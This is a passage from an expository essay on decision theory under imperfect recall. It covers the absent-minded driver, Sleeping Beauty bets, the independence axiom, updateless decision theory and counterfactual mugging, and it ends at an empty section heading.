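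The results agree because 4 − 6q is also the slope of the ex ante value, 4p − 3p², at p = q. A small change in policy alters what he does at both junctions, and its total effect is the sum of the effects at each junction, weighted by his chance of reaching it. His credences about which junction he is at are proportional to the same chances, so when he considers only his present action, he finds the ex ante effect of a change in policy divided by the average number of junctions he reaches per trip. If he uses these credences while varying his choice at both junctions together, he counts the effect at the second junction too often.

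Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same solution and proved that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test, but they did not accept that it was the only reasonable way to think. Aumann and his co-authors had said that controlling the other junction from the current one would take a "mysterious psychic process". In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein asked what mysterious process convinces a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. This is a fair question about the driver's beliefs, but the solution requires only that he cannot control what he does at the other junction, which can be true even if his choice now is evidence about it.

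The economist Itzhak Gilboa went further in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, recommending that such problems be described so that no decision-maker acts twice at indistinguishable points on the same path. The driver becomes two agents with the same goals, and chance determines which of them reaches the first junction. If both must use the same policy, they continue with probability 2/3. But the new game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The agent who continues comes first half the time, and then they get home, so the expected payoff is 2. The real driver cannot achieve this because he cannot tell which of the two agents he is. Gilboa's version therefore removes the paradox partly by changing the problem.

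The computer engineer Wei Dai asked why the driver should not work out the best plan again at each junction and follow it. This is updateless choice, which means acting on the policy that is best ex ante. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to that policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Wei Dai's post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, lists several drawbacks of varying only the present action while holding the action at the other junction fixed. For instance, if the driver cannot randomise, neither action is best if he would also take it at the other junction. He should exit here if he would continue there, and continue here if he would exit there, although continuing at both is plainly the best plan available. However, the updateless driver makes no use of the probability that he is at the first junction, and Wei Dai found this unsatisfying as an account of what the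 driver should believe.

A commenter on the post tried to keep that probability and let it vary with the policy. The expected payoff at a junction is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The commenter also pointed out that maximising it is a mistake, because a trip that reaches both junctions is counted twice in the average but yields only one payoff.

The same double counting explains an oddity that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed. In the bar, the driver values his trip at 4/3, but at any junction he values it at 1.6, even though he was certain to reach one. At a junction, he gives more weight to long trips because they contain more junctions, and only long trips can have a payoff above zero. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) observes that absent-mindedness can change probabilities this way even without new information.

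This can leave him worse off. Suppose a stranger at each junction offers him a payoff of 1.5 to end the trip. If he would refuse at the other junction, refusing here is worth 1.6, so he refuses and averages 4/3. If he would accept at the other junction, he must be at the first one now, where refusing is worth only 1, so he accepts and gets 1.5. Both policies pass the test of varying only the present action, but accepting is better. When he can randomise, the best ex ante policy always passes this test, but a worse one may pass too.

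### Sleeping Beauty and her bets

Philosophers usually discuss these questions through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

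Thirders, including Elga, answer 1/3. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could just as well wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday. The three possible wakings are therefore equally likely, and only one occurs if the coin lands heads. Halfers answer 1/2. David Lewis argued that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams, and argues from principles Lewis's followers accept that her credence in heads should be 1/2 while she dreams and lower once she learns that someone has woken her today.

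One way to test the answers is to let Beauty bet. At every waking, she can pay x for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Judged from Sunday, a policy of buying loses x if the coin lands heads and gains 2(1 − x) if it lands tails. Its expected value is

½·2(1 − x) − ½·x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy whenever the price is below 2/3 of a dollar.

What she does on waking depends on her credence and her decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what her present act brings about. She therefore ignores any ticket she might buy on the other day, because buying one now does not make her buy another. Under evidential decision theory, she considers what her act is evidence for. She will surely do the same whenever she is in the same position, so buying now is evidence that she buys on both days if the coin landed tails. The highest prices she would pay are as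 follows.

| Credence in tails | Counts only the present bet | Treats both bets as decided together |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (thirder) | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 1/2 (halfer) | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A thirder who counts only the present bet breaks even when (2/3)(1 − x) = x/3, or x = 2/3. A halfer who treats the bets as one decision repeats the calculation from Sunday and gets the same answer. A thirder who treats the bets as one decision will pay up to 4/5, because she counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and again in her winnings. The driver who arrived at 1/3 made the same mistake when he divided his credence between the junctions and then chose for both at once.

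R. A. Briggs set out this pattern in 2010 and concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Briggs's argument used Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a thirder who treats both bets as decided together buys tickets at 75 cents. She loses 75 cents if the coin lands heads and gains 50 cents if it lands tails. On Sunday, she is also offered a bet that pays her 62.5 cents on heads and costs her the same on tails. The bet is fair, so she has no reason to refuse it, but she then loses 12.5 cents overall however the coin lands.

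The halfer who counts only the present bet also does badly. Piccione and Rubinstein describe the same situation without the sleeping princess, and offer the agent a deal that gains $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. To the halfer, each deal looks worth 5 cents. But on tails she faces the deal twice, so accepting every time has an expected value of −45 cents.

For these arguments to be fair, the bookmaker must not use information that Beauty lacks. If he offered the deal only on Mondays and she knew this, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday. If she did not know, he would be profiting from deception and not from incoherence in her beliefs. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore had the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty.

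Bets cannot settle what Beauty should believe, because two of the four combinations lead to the right price. Even when memory is not at issue, a break-even price need not equal a probability. In Schwarz's example, a ticket pays $1 if an event with probability 1/2 occurs, and the seller refunds half of the losing tickets. A buyer should pay up to 2/3 of a dollar for the ticket while still believing that the event has probability 1/2. We can infer a credence from a price only if we know which decision theory is correct. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that evidential reasoning keeps a halfer from taking a bad bet, but thinks that Beauty should not reason that way, because whether a choice is rational depends on what it causes, not on what it is evidence for.

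The halfer is also less protected than the table suggests. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant in which evidential decision theorists accept a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument assumes that Beauty's choice is evidence about what she would do with different but symmetrical information. For example, if she sees heads one day, her choice must be evidence about what she would do if she saw tails and reasoned in the mirror-image way. An evidential decision theorist could avoid the loss by denying this connection, but it is hard to see why she should if she already treats her choice as evidence about what she would do in an identical situation.

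Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes the general method behind these arguments, which is to derive actions from a theory of self-locating belief and then ask whether they seem reasonable on reflection. Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer later applied it to single-agent problems of imperfect recall in general. They found that the two pairings that give Beauty the right price are also compatible with ex ante optimal policies in these problems. An agent with thirder credences who considers only what the present action causes has no reason to depart from such a policy. The same is true of an evidential agent with a generalised form of "double halfer" credences, which keep heads at 1/2 even if Beauty learns that it is Monday. So the agreement in the table does not depend on the simple structure of her bets.

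### Does independence apply to self-locating probabilities?

Beauty's winnings on Monday and Tuesday add up, so she can value each ticket without knowing whether she has bought another. Wei Dai (2009) argued in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that the independence axiom no longer makes sense when results at different places affect each other's value. Dai finds the axiom plausible for ordinary probabilities because only one possible world is actual. But when the probability is of being in one place rather than another, both places are in the same world, and what happens in one can affect the value of what happens in the other.

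In Wei Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep. You and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be it. You are certain to succeed if you both press C, but have only a 50% chance if you both press A.

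We can also describe the outcomes locally, by what happens to the person pressing the button. You have no preference between getting vaccine A and vaccine B. As far as you know, button C gives you an even chance of either. By independence, you should be indifferent between C and A, but C is clearly better. The parent who preferred tossing a coin to giving the car to either child had preferences of the same form, but only one of her children gets the car, while in this game both of the supposed alternatives happen.

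We could instead describe each outcome by what happens to both people. Button A then gives both of them vaccine A, and button C gives each of them a different vaccine. Expected utility theory gives the right answer, since C succeeds with probability 1 and A with probability 1/2. But these results are the same whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability of being the original does not affect the decision. Wei Dai concluded that a "probability of being at a location" needs a new meaning within a broader decision theory, and that until it has one, it is not fully clear what people disagree about when they discuss Sleeping Beauty.

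Some readers thought the example showed only that the problem had been badly described. One replied that an agent whose possible future states interact has not represented them correctly, and that a critic of the standard model should produce a case that another model handles better. Another restated the game with two strangers in numbered rooms. Each can press "1", "2" or "my room number", and they win $100 if their buttons stand for different numbers. The solution is obvious, so the commenter asked what was so interesting about the game.

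These replies are right that expected utility theory can solve the game, but they solve it by describing both rooms at once, as Wei Dai said an agent would have to do. Samuelson's defence of independence fails here because the two rooms are not mutually exclusive and the vaccines complement each other. Independence and the theorem still apply to lotteries over complete histories, judged ex ante. But independence does not apply to supposed lotteries whose branches are "I am here" and "I am there", unless the results in the two places contribute separately to what the agent wants.

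Vladimir Nesov, another participant, proposed choosing a whole strategy for every place the agent might be. An agent that doesn't know where it is can then carry out fewer strategies, because it must act the same way in situations it cannot distinguish. Nesov thought the problem also extended beyond self-location, since agents in different possible worlds could benefit each other too. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two agents will exist, and whichever exists can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 3 units of what the other would have wanted. Each agent's expected gain is 0.5 if each serves itself and 1.5 if each serves the other. The branches do exclude each other here, so if Nesov is right, even the ordinary argument for independence holds only approximately. The commenter who had blamed bad representation disagreed, because an agent that knows how the coin fell can no longer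 gain anything in the other branch.

### Finding good policies and the value of remembering

An agent who reasons from inside the room can miss the best strategy in the vaccine game, even though it is obvious. Suppose you expect the other person to choose between A and B by tossing a coin. Whatever you press, there is an even chance that you get different vaccines, so each button gives a 75% chance of success. You therefore have no reason not to toss a coin yourself. This policy passes the test of varying only the present action, although pressing C would guarantee success.

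*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains why this happens. It proves that if an agent has thirder credences and considers only what its present action causes, the policies it will stand by are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the ex ante problem, where no small change brings a gain proportional to its size. A best policy always has this property, but a policy that is only locally optimal can have it too. So can the coin toss between A and B, because small moves from it towards C bring only a very slight gain at first.

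The result also makes such policies easier to look for, because an agent can start with any policy and improve it in small steps by gradient descent. Finding one to high precision is complete for CLS, a class of problems that local improvement always solves eventually but may take very long to solve. Finding the best of these policies is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method exists if, as most computer scientists believe, P and NP are different. It is also NP-hard to find a policy that an evidential agent with double-halfer credences will keep. Both ways of reasoning from inside the problem are compatible with the best plan, but neither makes it easy to find.

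Forgetting is less severe and causes fewer problems in A-loss recall games, where any loss of memory comes from players forgetting their own earlier actions, and no player passes through two indistinguishable decision points on the same path. According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), time-consistent policies in these games are the same as ex ante best ones, and a player can compute a best response efficiently. In other games, time-consistent and ex ante best policies can differ even without absent-mindedness. For example, an agent may learn something it will forget before a later choice, and want to revise its plan for that choice while it still has the information.

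Some games of imperfect recall with several players have no Nash equilibrium in which each player randomises afresh at every decision. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended the approach of varying only the present action to these games and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass kept the ex ante view, in which players choose their strategies before the game and commit to them. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how hard it is to compute Nash equilibria and the equilibria of causal and evidential reasoners. Some of these problems belong to complexity classes thought to be harder than NP.

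Some methods can still work well in practice despite these worst-case results. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first set of benchmarks for such problems. Its 61 test cases include teams with limited communication, systems that handle private information, and AI agents that people test in simulation. Regret matching, a family of algorithms that had been very successful in two-player zero-sum games, consistently found locally optimal policies faster than standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. (Regret here means a running total of how much better each action would have done, not a feeling.) A locally optimal policy is one that small changes cannot improve, so an algorithm can find one quickly without finding the best policy overall.

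For an agent acting alone, a better memory cannot lower the value of the best plan, because the agent can ignore what it remembers. If the driver could remember the first junction, he would get home every time, and his trip would be worth 4 instead of 4/3. But when other people respond to what an agent remembers, everyone may be better off if it forgets. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that giving one player perfect recall can reduce every player's payoff to an arbitrarily small fraction of what it was.

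In a used-car sale, both sides can be worse off if the seller remembers what he learned about the car. A car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth $8,000 to the seller and $10,000 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to the seller and $2,000 to the buyer. The price is fixed at $5,000. If the seller inspects the car but forgets the result before deciding, the car is worth $4,000 on average to him and $6,000 to the buyer, so they trade and each expects to gain $1,000. If he remembers, he will sell only a bad car. The buyer knows this and refuses to buy, so neither gains anything.

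## Choosing a whole policy in advance

The absent-minded driver compared whole trips when he made his plan in the bar, so the plan did not depend on the probability that he was at the first junction. If agents always chose this way, they could make decisions without any probability of "being here".

Fallenstein wrote *Why you must maximize expected utility* to prepare for a series on agents that are unsure of their own location or existence, and it ends with the question of whether such agents should maximize expected utility. An agent could apply decision theory at each moment to the actions then available, taking into account what it expects to do later. Or it could choose only once, at the start, among what Fallenstein calls giant lookup tables, which are policies that list an action for every situation the agent might face.

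One commenter saw no difference between the two methods. They argued that an agent can only fill in a table by applying the first method to every possible future, so it may as well wait and see which future occurs. Another commenter offered the absent-minded driver as a counterexample.

The first commenter is right about most ordinary decisions. Suppose the agent will make some observation o and then take the action a(o) that its table lists. If the result depends only on the action taken after that observation, and the policy does not affect which observation the agent makes, the policy is worth

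Σ P(o) × V(o, a(o)),

where V is the expected utility of the action given the observation. Each term contains one entry of the table, so the agent can choose each entry separately, either in advance or when the time comes. The two methods can disagree if the agent uses one entry several times, as the driver does, or if an entry for one observation affects what happens after another.

Fallenstein announced a next post called "Dealing with time", but it does not seem to have appeared under that title. Fallenstein returned to the subject in 2014 with *SUDT* ("simple updateless decision theory"), a toy theory whose definition includes the single choice among tables. Fallenstein defended this approach with examples rather than a general proof, and conceded in the comments that one rival interpretation still needed an answer. The later work therefore favours the second method but does not fully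 settle the question.

### The procedure

Updateless choice, in its simplest form, has five steps.

1. List the possible worlds, with the probability that each had before the agent observed anything.
2. List the policies.
3. For each policy, work out the complete history of each world, including what anyone who copies or predicts the agent would do.
4. Multiply the utility of each history by the prior probability of its world, and add up the results.
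5. Pick the policy with the highest total, and take the action it lists for the actual observation.

The value of a policy π is Σ P(w)u(h(w, π)), where h(w, π) is the history of world w under that policy. The agent uses its observation only in the last step, to look up the action the policy assigns to it, and never to remove a world from the sum.

Wei Dai first described a theory of this kind in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program that receives an input, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The possible worlds are also programs, and some of them run the agent's program at one or more places. The agent looks for every place where a world depends on the agent's output for its present input, and picks the output with the best overall consequences, without having to work out which of these places it occupies.

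This first version chose an output for one input at a time, which can fail when two copies receive different inputs. Suppose the copies are in rooms 1 and 2, and both win if one presses the left button and the other the right. The copy in room 1 cannot tell which button is better without knowing what the program returns in room 2. Wei Dai corrected this in 2010. As McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the corrected program first calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, then applies the best one to its input. Both copies do the same calculation, so they arrive at the same mapping, such as "left in room 1, right in room 2".

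An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an AI draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball will be red. It gets a higher score for giving a higher probability to the colour that comes up. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so the AI begins with 1/2 and says 4/9 next if the first ball is red. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same answers, but the updateless AI gives them because they belong to the policy with the best average score.

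*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) applied the same approach to Sleeping Beauty. Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for anthropic reasoning, which takes one's own existence or location as evidence. Over many runs of the experiment, the coin lands heads in half of the runs, but only a third of Beauty's wakings follow heads. Armstrong therefore uses only what thirders and halfers agree on, such as the fairness of the coin, Beauty's utility function, and the fact that her copies are identical.

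Once the probability of "being here" is removed, the right bet depends on what the copies want for each other. Suppose a coin toss creates one person on heads and two identical people on tails, and each can pay x for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If they care about everyone's total winnings, they should pay up to 2/3 of a dollar, by the same calculation as for Beauty's bets judged from Sunday. If they care about average winnings, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ½·x, and they should pay only up to 1/2. The first group bets as we would expect thirders to and the second as we would expect halfers to, although both use the same probability for the coin. For selfish copies, the answer depends on what selfishness means, and Armstrong describes two versions that lead to different decisions.

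Armstrong relies on the principle that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless it will forget the commitment or have different preferences by then. On Sunday, Beauty can bind both of her later selves, but on Monday she cannot bind her Tuesday self. Someone created after the coin toss could not have made a plan on Sunday. Armstrong covers such cases with a second principle, that agents facing identical choices with identical consequences and probabilities should decide alike, however the problem arose. To motivate this principle, Armstrong supposes that Beauty takes an extra drug that makes her forget her life before Monday but leaves her preferences and knowledge intact. She would then be in the same position as someone newly created. For agents who are not identical, Armstrong uses beliefs about how their decisions are linked. These beliefs are true if the agents hold them.

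### Counterfactual mugging

The hardest test of updateless choice is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

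| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updateless agent pays. This is the best policy even if Omega is not a very good predictor. If Omega predicts correctly with probability a, whichever policy the agent has, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is above 0.505.

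An agent that updates on the coin landing tails sees only a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse when Omega asks, although they would see the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Such an agent should be willing to spend up to $4,950 beforehand on a device that would force it to pay, but an updateless agent gets the same benefit without the device.

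Updating can also give bad advice when the evidence does not rule out either result. *SUDT* discusses a problem that Fallenstein credits to the LessWrong participant Psy-Kosh. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks everyone to name a side of the coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks one person chosen at random. The group wins if everyone who is asked names the side that came up.

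Judged in advance, a policy of answering "tails" wins 99.9% of the time. But anyone who is asked should be about 99.9% sure that the coin landed heads, because they were certain to be asked if it landed heads and had only a one-in-a-million chance of being asked if it landed tails. That belief is accurate, since nearly all the people Omega asks are asked after heads. If they also reason that everyone will answer alike, they will all say "heads", and the group will win only once in a thousand games.

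The thirder who pays too much for Beauty's ticket makes a similar mistake. Here, each person in the group counts its size twice, once in the probability of heads and again in assuming that one decision settles everybody's answer. For a similar problem, one commenter on *SUDT* suggested that people keep the updated probability but take only partial responsibility for a joint decision. If each person takes a millionth of the responsibility when the coin lands heads and all of it when the coin lands tails, "tails" is again by far the better answer. So the problem alone is not an argument against updating, but calculating by policy removes the need to decide how to divide responsibility.

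### Independence before and after the coin lands

The agent that pays Omega chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Each policy gives a lottery over complete histories, and the agent's ranking of these lotteries satisfies the independence axiom.

This is harder to see after the coin lands. Let p be losing $100 and q be losing nothing. The agent prefers q to p, and would not give $100 to a stranger who simply asked. But after tails, it chooses p when it could have q. Someone who arrives at that moment and ignores heads as irrelevant will think the agent prefers an even chance of p to an even chance of q, contrary to its preference for q over p.

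However, independence applies only if the other half of both lotteries is the same. The two policies give these lotteries:

- pay: ½(lose $100) + ½(gain $10,000)
- refuse: ½(lose nothing) + ½(gain nothing)

The results on heads differ, so a preference for q over p does not require the agent to refuse. Suppose Omega instead gave the agent $10,000 on heads whatever it predicted. The lotteries would then have the same result on heads, so independence would require the agent to refuse, and the updateless agent would do so.

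Samuelson's argument for the axiom does not apply to Omega's original game, because the results on heads differ by $10,000. So the conflict with independence disappears without any reference to the agent's feelings or memories.

This also distinguishes the updateless agent from Machina's, which counts risks it has already borne. Machina's agent has values that are not linear in probability, so it cares about a past risk even if its choice affects nothing in the other branch. The updateless expected utility maximiser considers the other branch only because its policy changes what happens there.

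*On The Independence Axiom* draws a stronger conclusion from updateless choice, that the most coherent agents may be those that violate independence. Ihor bases this on a quotation from Scott Garrabrant, who objects that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out. The conclusion goes too far, since the agent that pays Omega satisfies independence. But Garrabrant's objection does weaken a major argument for the axiom, Hammond's theorem. An agent that pays Omega but refuses the stranger is not consequentialist in Hammond's sense, so the theorem cannot show that it must maximise expected utility.

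Ihor also concedes that independence is almost trivially true for an agent that makes a single choice among lookup tables. This concedes too much, because an agent can make that single choice by Buchak's formula and violate independence. With the function used earlier, r(p) = (p + p⁴)/2, a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of about 0.28. If Omega's prize is only $200 and utility is proportional to money, a policy of paying is worth ½·200 − ½·100 = 50 to an expected utility maximiser. It is worth −100 + 0.28 × 300, or about −16, to an agent using Buchak's formula, so this agent refuses.

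Whether a way of scoring gambles is safe from exploitation depends on how the agent plans. An agent using Buchak's formula can avoid the money pump if it foresees a finite series of offers, chooses a complete plan for them, and carries it out, as a resolute agent does. The formula ranks one plan above another if the first does at least as well in every case and better in some case that could happen. The plan the agent chooses therefore cannot do worse in every case than refusing all the offers. This guarantee does not cover offers the agent failed to foresee.

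Some agents that violate independence would rather not receive free information, because they know that it would change their later choices. An agent that chooses whole policies has no such reason to refuse it, since it can ignore the information, just as it can ignore a better memory. This holds for any ranking of policies that does not depend on which other policies are available, unless other people respond to what the agent knows, as the buyer of the used car did.

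### Whether the game is over

In the discussion of *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, one commenter argued that an agent facing counterfactual mugging should keep its $100 "because the game is over" and paying cannot bring it any money in a branch that did not happen. Another thought it best for the agent to resolve to be trustworthy before the toss, but to keep the money after tails and become trustworthy later, if more such offers seemed likely.

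Nesov replied that an agent could have decided beforehand anything it can decide after seeing the coin, by adding "if the coin lands tails" to its plan. Its later decision carries out a conditional plan that its mind already contained. This is a good reason not to treat the later decision as a surprise. But if Omega predicts correctly, the plan "agree now and refuse after tails" is the same as the policy of refusing, and the agent earns nothing on heads.

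The reply explains why an agent would want to be the kind that pays, but it does not show that an agent who has seen tails and cares only about money in the actual world has any reason to pay. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating payment as something like cooperation with one's past self, and keeping that separate from decision theory. This seems a more accurate description, since the past self was the one who stood to benefit, but it does not explain why the present self should cooperate.

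A commenter on *SUDT* put the objection in terms of preferences, saying that an agent might care only about what happens in its own world. Fallenstein agreed that such an agent should not pay, because the theory takes an agent's values as given. An agent that cares w times as much about the heads world as about its own should pay when 10,000w is more than 100, so w must exceed 0.01. If the prize were only $101, w would have to exceed about 0.99.

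Updating can therefore be described as indifference to worlds in which the agent does not make its present observation. Fallenstein had not yet answered this rival interpretation. One of Fallenstein's reasons for rejecting it was that updating and indifference can differ when a decision affects whether the agent exists to make it. A related example shows how indifference to other worlds can lead an agent to choose badly.

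Suppose humanity has either flourished or died out, with equal prior probability, and Omega may wake a sleeper and hand them a button whose only effect is to hurt whoever presses it. Omega does this if humanity flourished and Omega predicts that the sleeper will press, or if humanity died out and Omega predicts that they won't. Let flourishing be worth 1,000 and the pain −1. Judged in advance, the policy of pressing is worth 499.5 and the policy of not pressing is worth 500, so the sleeper should not press. But a sleeper who treats the choice as evidence will press, because pressing means that humanity has almost certainly flourished. A sleeper who is indifferent to every world in which they do not receive the button will also press. A causal decision theorist will not, because the button cannot affect what has already happened to humanity. The example counts against some ways of combining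 updating with prediction, but not against all updating.

Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, has also questioned whether it handles counterfactual mugging correctly. If an updateless agent is copied, both copies still care about the first copy to the same degree, whereas each copy of a selfish person cares more about itself. He argued that until we know whether this kind of selfishness is a mistake, it is hard to be sure that the updateless answer is right.

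### Which prior, and how much to ignore

The best policy depends on the prior, so the agent must decide which of its past beliefs to use. In counterfactual mugging, paying is best if the prior probability of heads is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. An agent that judges from the moment before the toss uses 1/2. But Omega might have tossed the coin a million years ago, when the agent had no beliefs, or used a digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that can calculate the digit was never uncertain about it in the usual sense. To justify paying, it would have to judge the policy while ignoring some arithmetic.

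*Towards a New Decision Theory* does not solve this problem. It assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for mathematical facts, and calls the use of expected utility for uncertainty about those facts a placeholder. In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Wei Dai wrote that as far as he knew, the problem was still open.

Ignoring too much is also dangerous. Suppose an agent's prior gives a small probability to a being that would hugely reward anyone whose policy is to ignore fire alarms, even after overwhelming evidence that the being does not exist. If the reward is large enough, the best policy, judged by the prior, is to ignore the alarms whatever the agent later learns. An agent that updated would soon stop taking the being seriously. But an agent that responds to everything it learns can be exploited by others who control what it learns,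 and it gives up the gains from problems like Omega's. How much an agent should ignore therefore depends on which of these situations it expects to meet, and it needs a prior to judge that.

Real agents also cannot examine all the policies. Twenty yes-or-no observations can produce about a million different situations, and with two actions in each, the number of lookup tables has more than 300,000 digits. Fallenstein compares the perfect reasoner that could choose among them to a Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that nobody can build but that still helps engineers understand real ones.

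Another objection is that a good way of choosing does not tell us what to believe. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends evidential decision theorists who update on their own existence or location, and holds that such updates are justified independently of how well they work in decisions. An updateless agent can accept this. It can have a view about how likely it is to be Monday without using that probability to choose a policy, just as a person whom Omega asks can correctly be almost certain of heads without using that belief to choose one.

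### What coherence can constrain in a single choice

Tests of independence compare an agent's choices from different menus. An agent that chooses one lookup table for its whole life chooses from only one menu, so some utility function will fit whatever table it picks. Fallenstein raises the same difficulty about large decisions, such as how to save the world, which nobody faces repeatedly under slightly different conditions.

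Fallenstein answers that we have to settle on general principles before we know which options we will have. In the post's illustration, a person writes a formula for a genie, and the genie later uses it to pick the best of the available tables. The formula must rank every table that might be available, so the axioms can constrain its rankings even if the genie uses it only once.

A single table can also observably violate the axioms, because it contains many choices. In Gustafsson's version of the Allais problem, a fair coin determines whether the agent chooses between gambles 1 and 2 or between gambles 3 and 4. An expected utility maximiser who cares only about money can choose the table "1 after heads, 4 after tails" only if it is indifferent between the gambles in each pair. A person who picks this table, and would pay even a small amount to avoid replacing either entry, therefore violates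 independence without facing a second menu.

This test assumes that winning nothing after gamble 2 is the same outcome as winning nothing after gamble 4. Someone who feels regret can deny this, so choosing a whole policy in advance still requires deciding what belongs in an outcome.

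## Agents that include themselves in their model of the world

A person who picks the table "1 after heads, 4 after tails" can reply to the charge of inconsistency that winning nothing after gamble 2 is worse than winning nothing after gamble 4. Savage's theory does not easily accommodate this reply. The agent has beliefs about states of the world and chooses acts, and the theory keeps the two separate, so the agent has no beliefs about its own choice. Other theories let the agent reason about its own choices, beliefs and memories, instead of treating it as a "Cartesian dualist" outside its own world. Impossible lotteries then disappear almost at once, but the agent has to predict itself, and its prediction can affect which choice is best.

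### Propositions in place of lotteries

In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, to which Bradley and Stefánsson added counterfactuals, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and an act is simply one that the agent can make true. If p₁, …, pₙ are mutually exclusive and between them cover every way in which p could be true, the desirability of p is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

"I won nothing and remember refusing a sure prize" is one way for "I choose 1B" to be true. If that outcome has a desirability of −0.8 and the prizes keep their earlier values, the formula gives 1B a desirability of about 0.996, so the agent takes the certain $24,000. Expected utility theory gave the same figure but also required the agent to rank lotteries that nobody could offer.

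The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this contrast to refused prizes. If an outcome includes the fact that the agent could have had a risk-free alternative, Savage's theory requires the agent to rank nonsensical acts, while Jeffrey's requires it to rank only propositions it thinks possible. Including the agent's memory of the refusal in the outcome is a small extension of this example.

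The framework requires the agent to rank combinations formed with "and", "or" and "not", but an "or" differs from a lottery because its odds come from the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about what it will do, rather than from an organiser. For example, the proposition "either I take the $24,000, or I refuse it and win nothing" has a desirability of about 0.95 if the agent thinks it is equally likely to take the money or choose 1B, and about 0.62 if it is 90% sure that it will choose 1B.

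Coarse descriptions of outcomes also stop causing problems. Suppose the agent thinks that if it goes home with nothing, there is a one in four chance that it will have refused a fortune. "I win nothing" then has a desirability of −0.2, the weighted average of −0.8 if it refused a fortune and 0 if it didn't. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, the framework's recommendations don't depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities, while those of Savage's theory may differ between coarse and fine versions of the same problem.

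*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) compares Savage's theory with Jeffrey and Bolker's and names two requirements that only the second meets. Richness means that the model contains every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about the agent. Austerity means that it contains nothing the agent is certain cannot happen. One reader replied that Savage's theory can be rich too if we stretch the meanings of "state" and "act". That seems right, but the theory would still not be austere.

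Another reader asked how austerity affects counterfactuals, since a strong version excludes those whose premise the agent knows to be false. The reply was that many of these counterfactuals are really lessons for the future. Someone who picks the worse of two rooms and says "I should have entered room B" may be learning how to choose between the next two rooms. A person who loses gamble 1B once and never plays again can't use the thought "I would have had $24,000" in this way. Even a strictly austere agent can still mind the refusal of the $24,000 and the memory of it, because both are real, but it has difficulty expressing the money it would have had.

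### The axioms and their price

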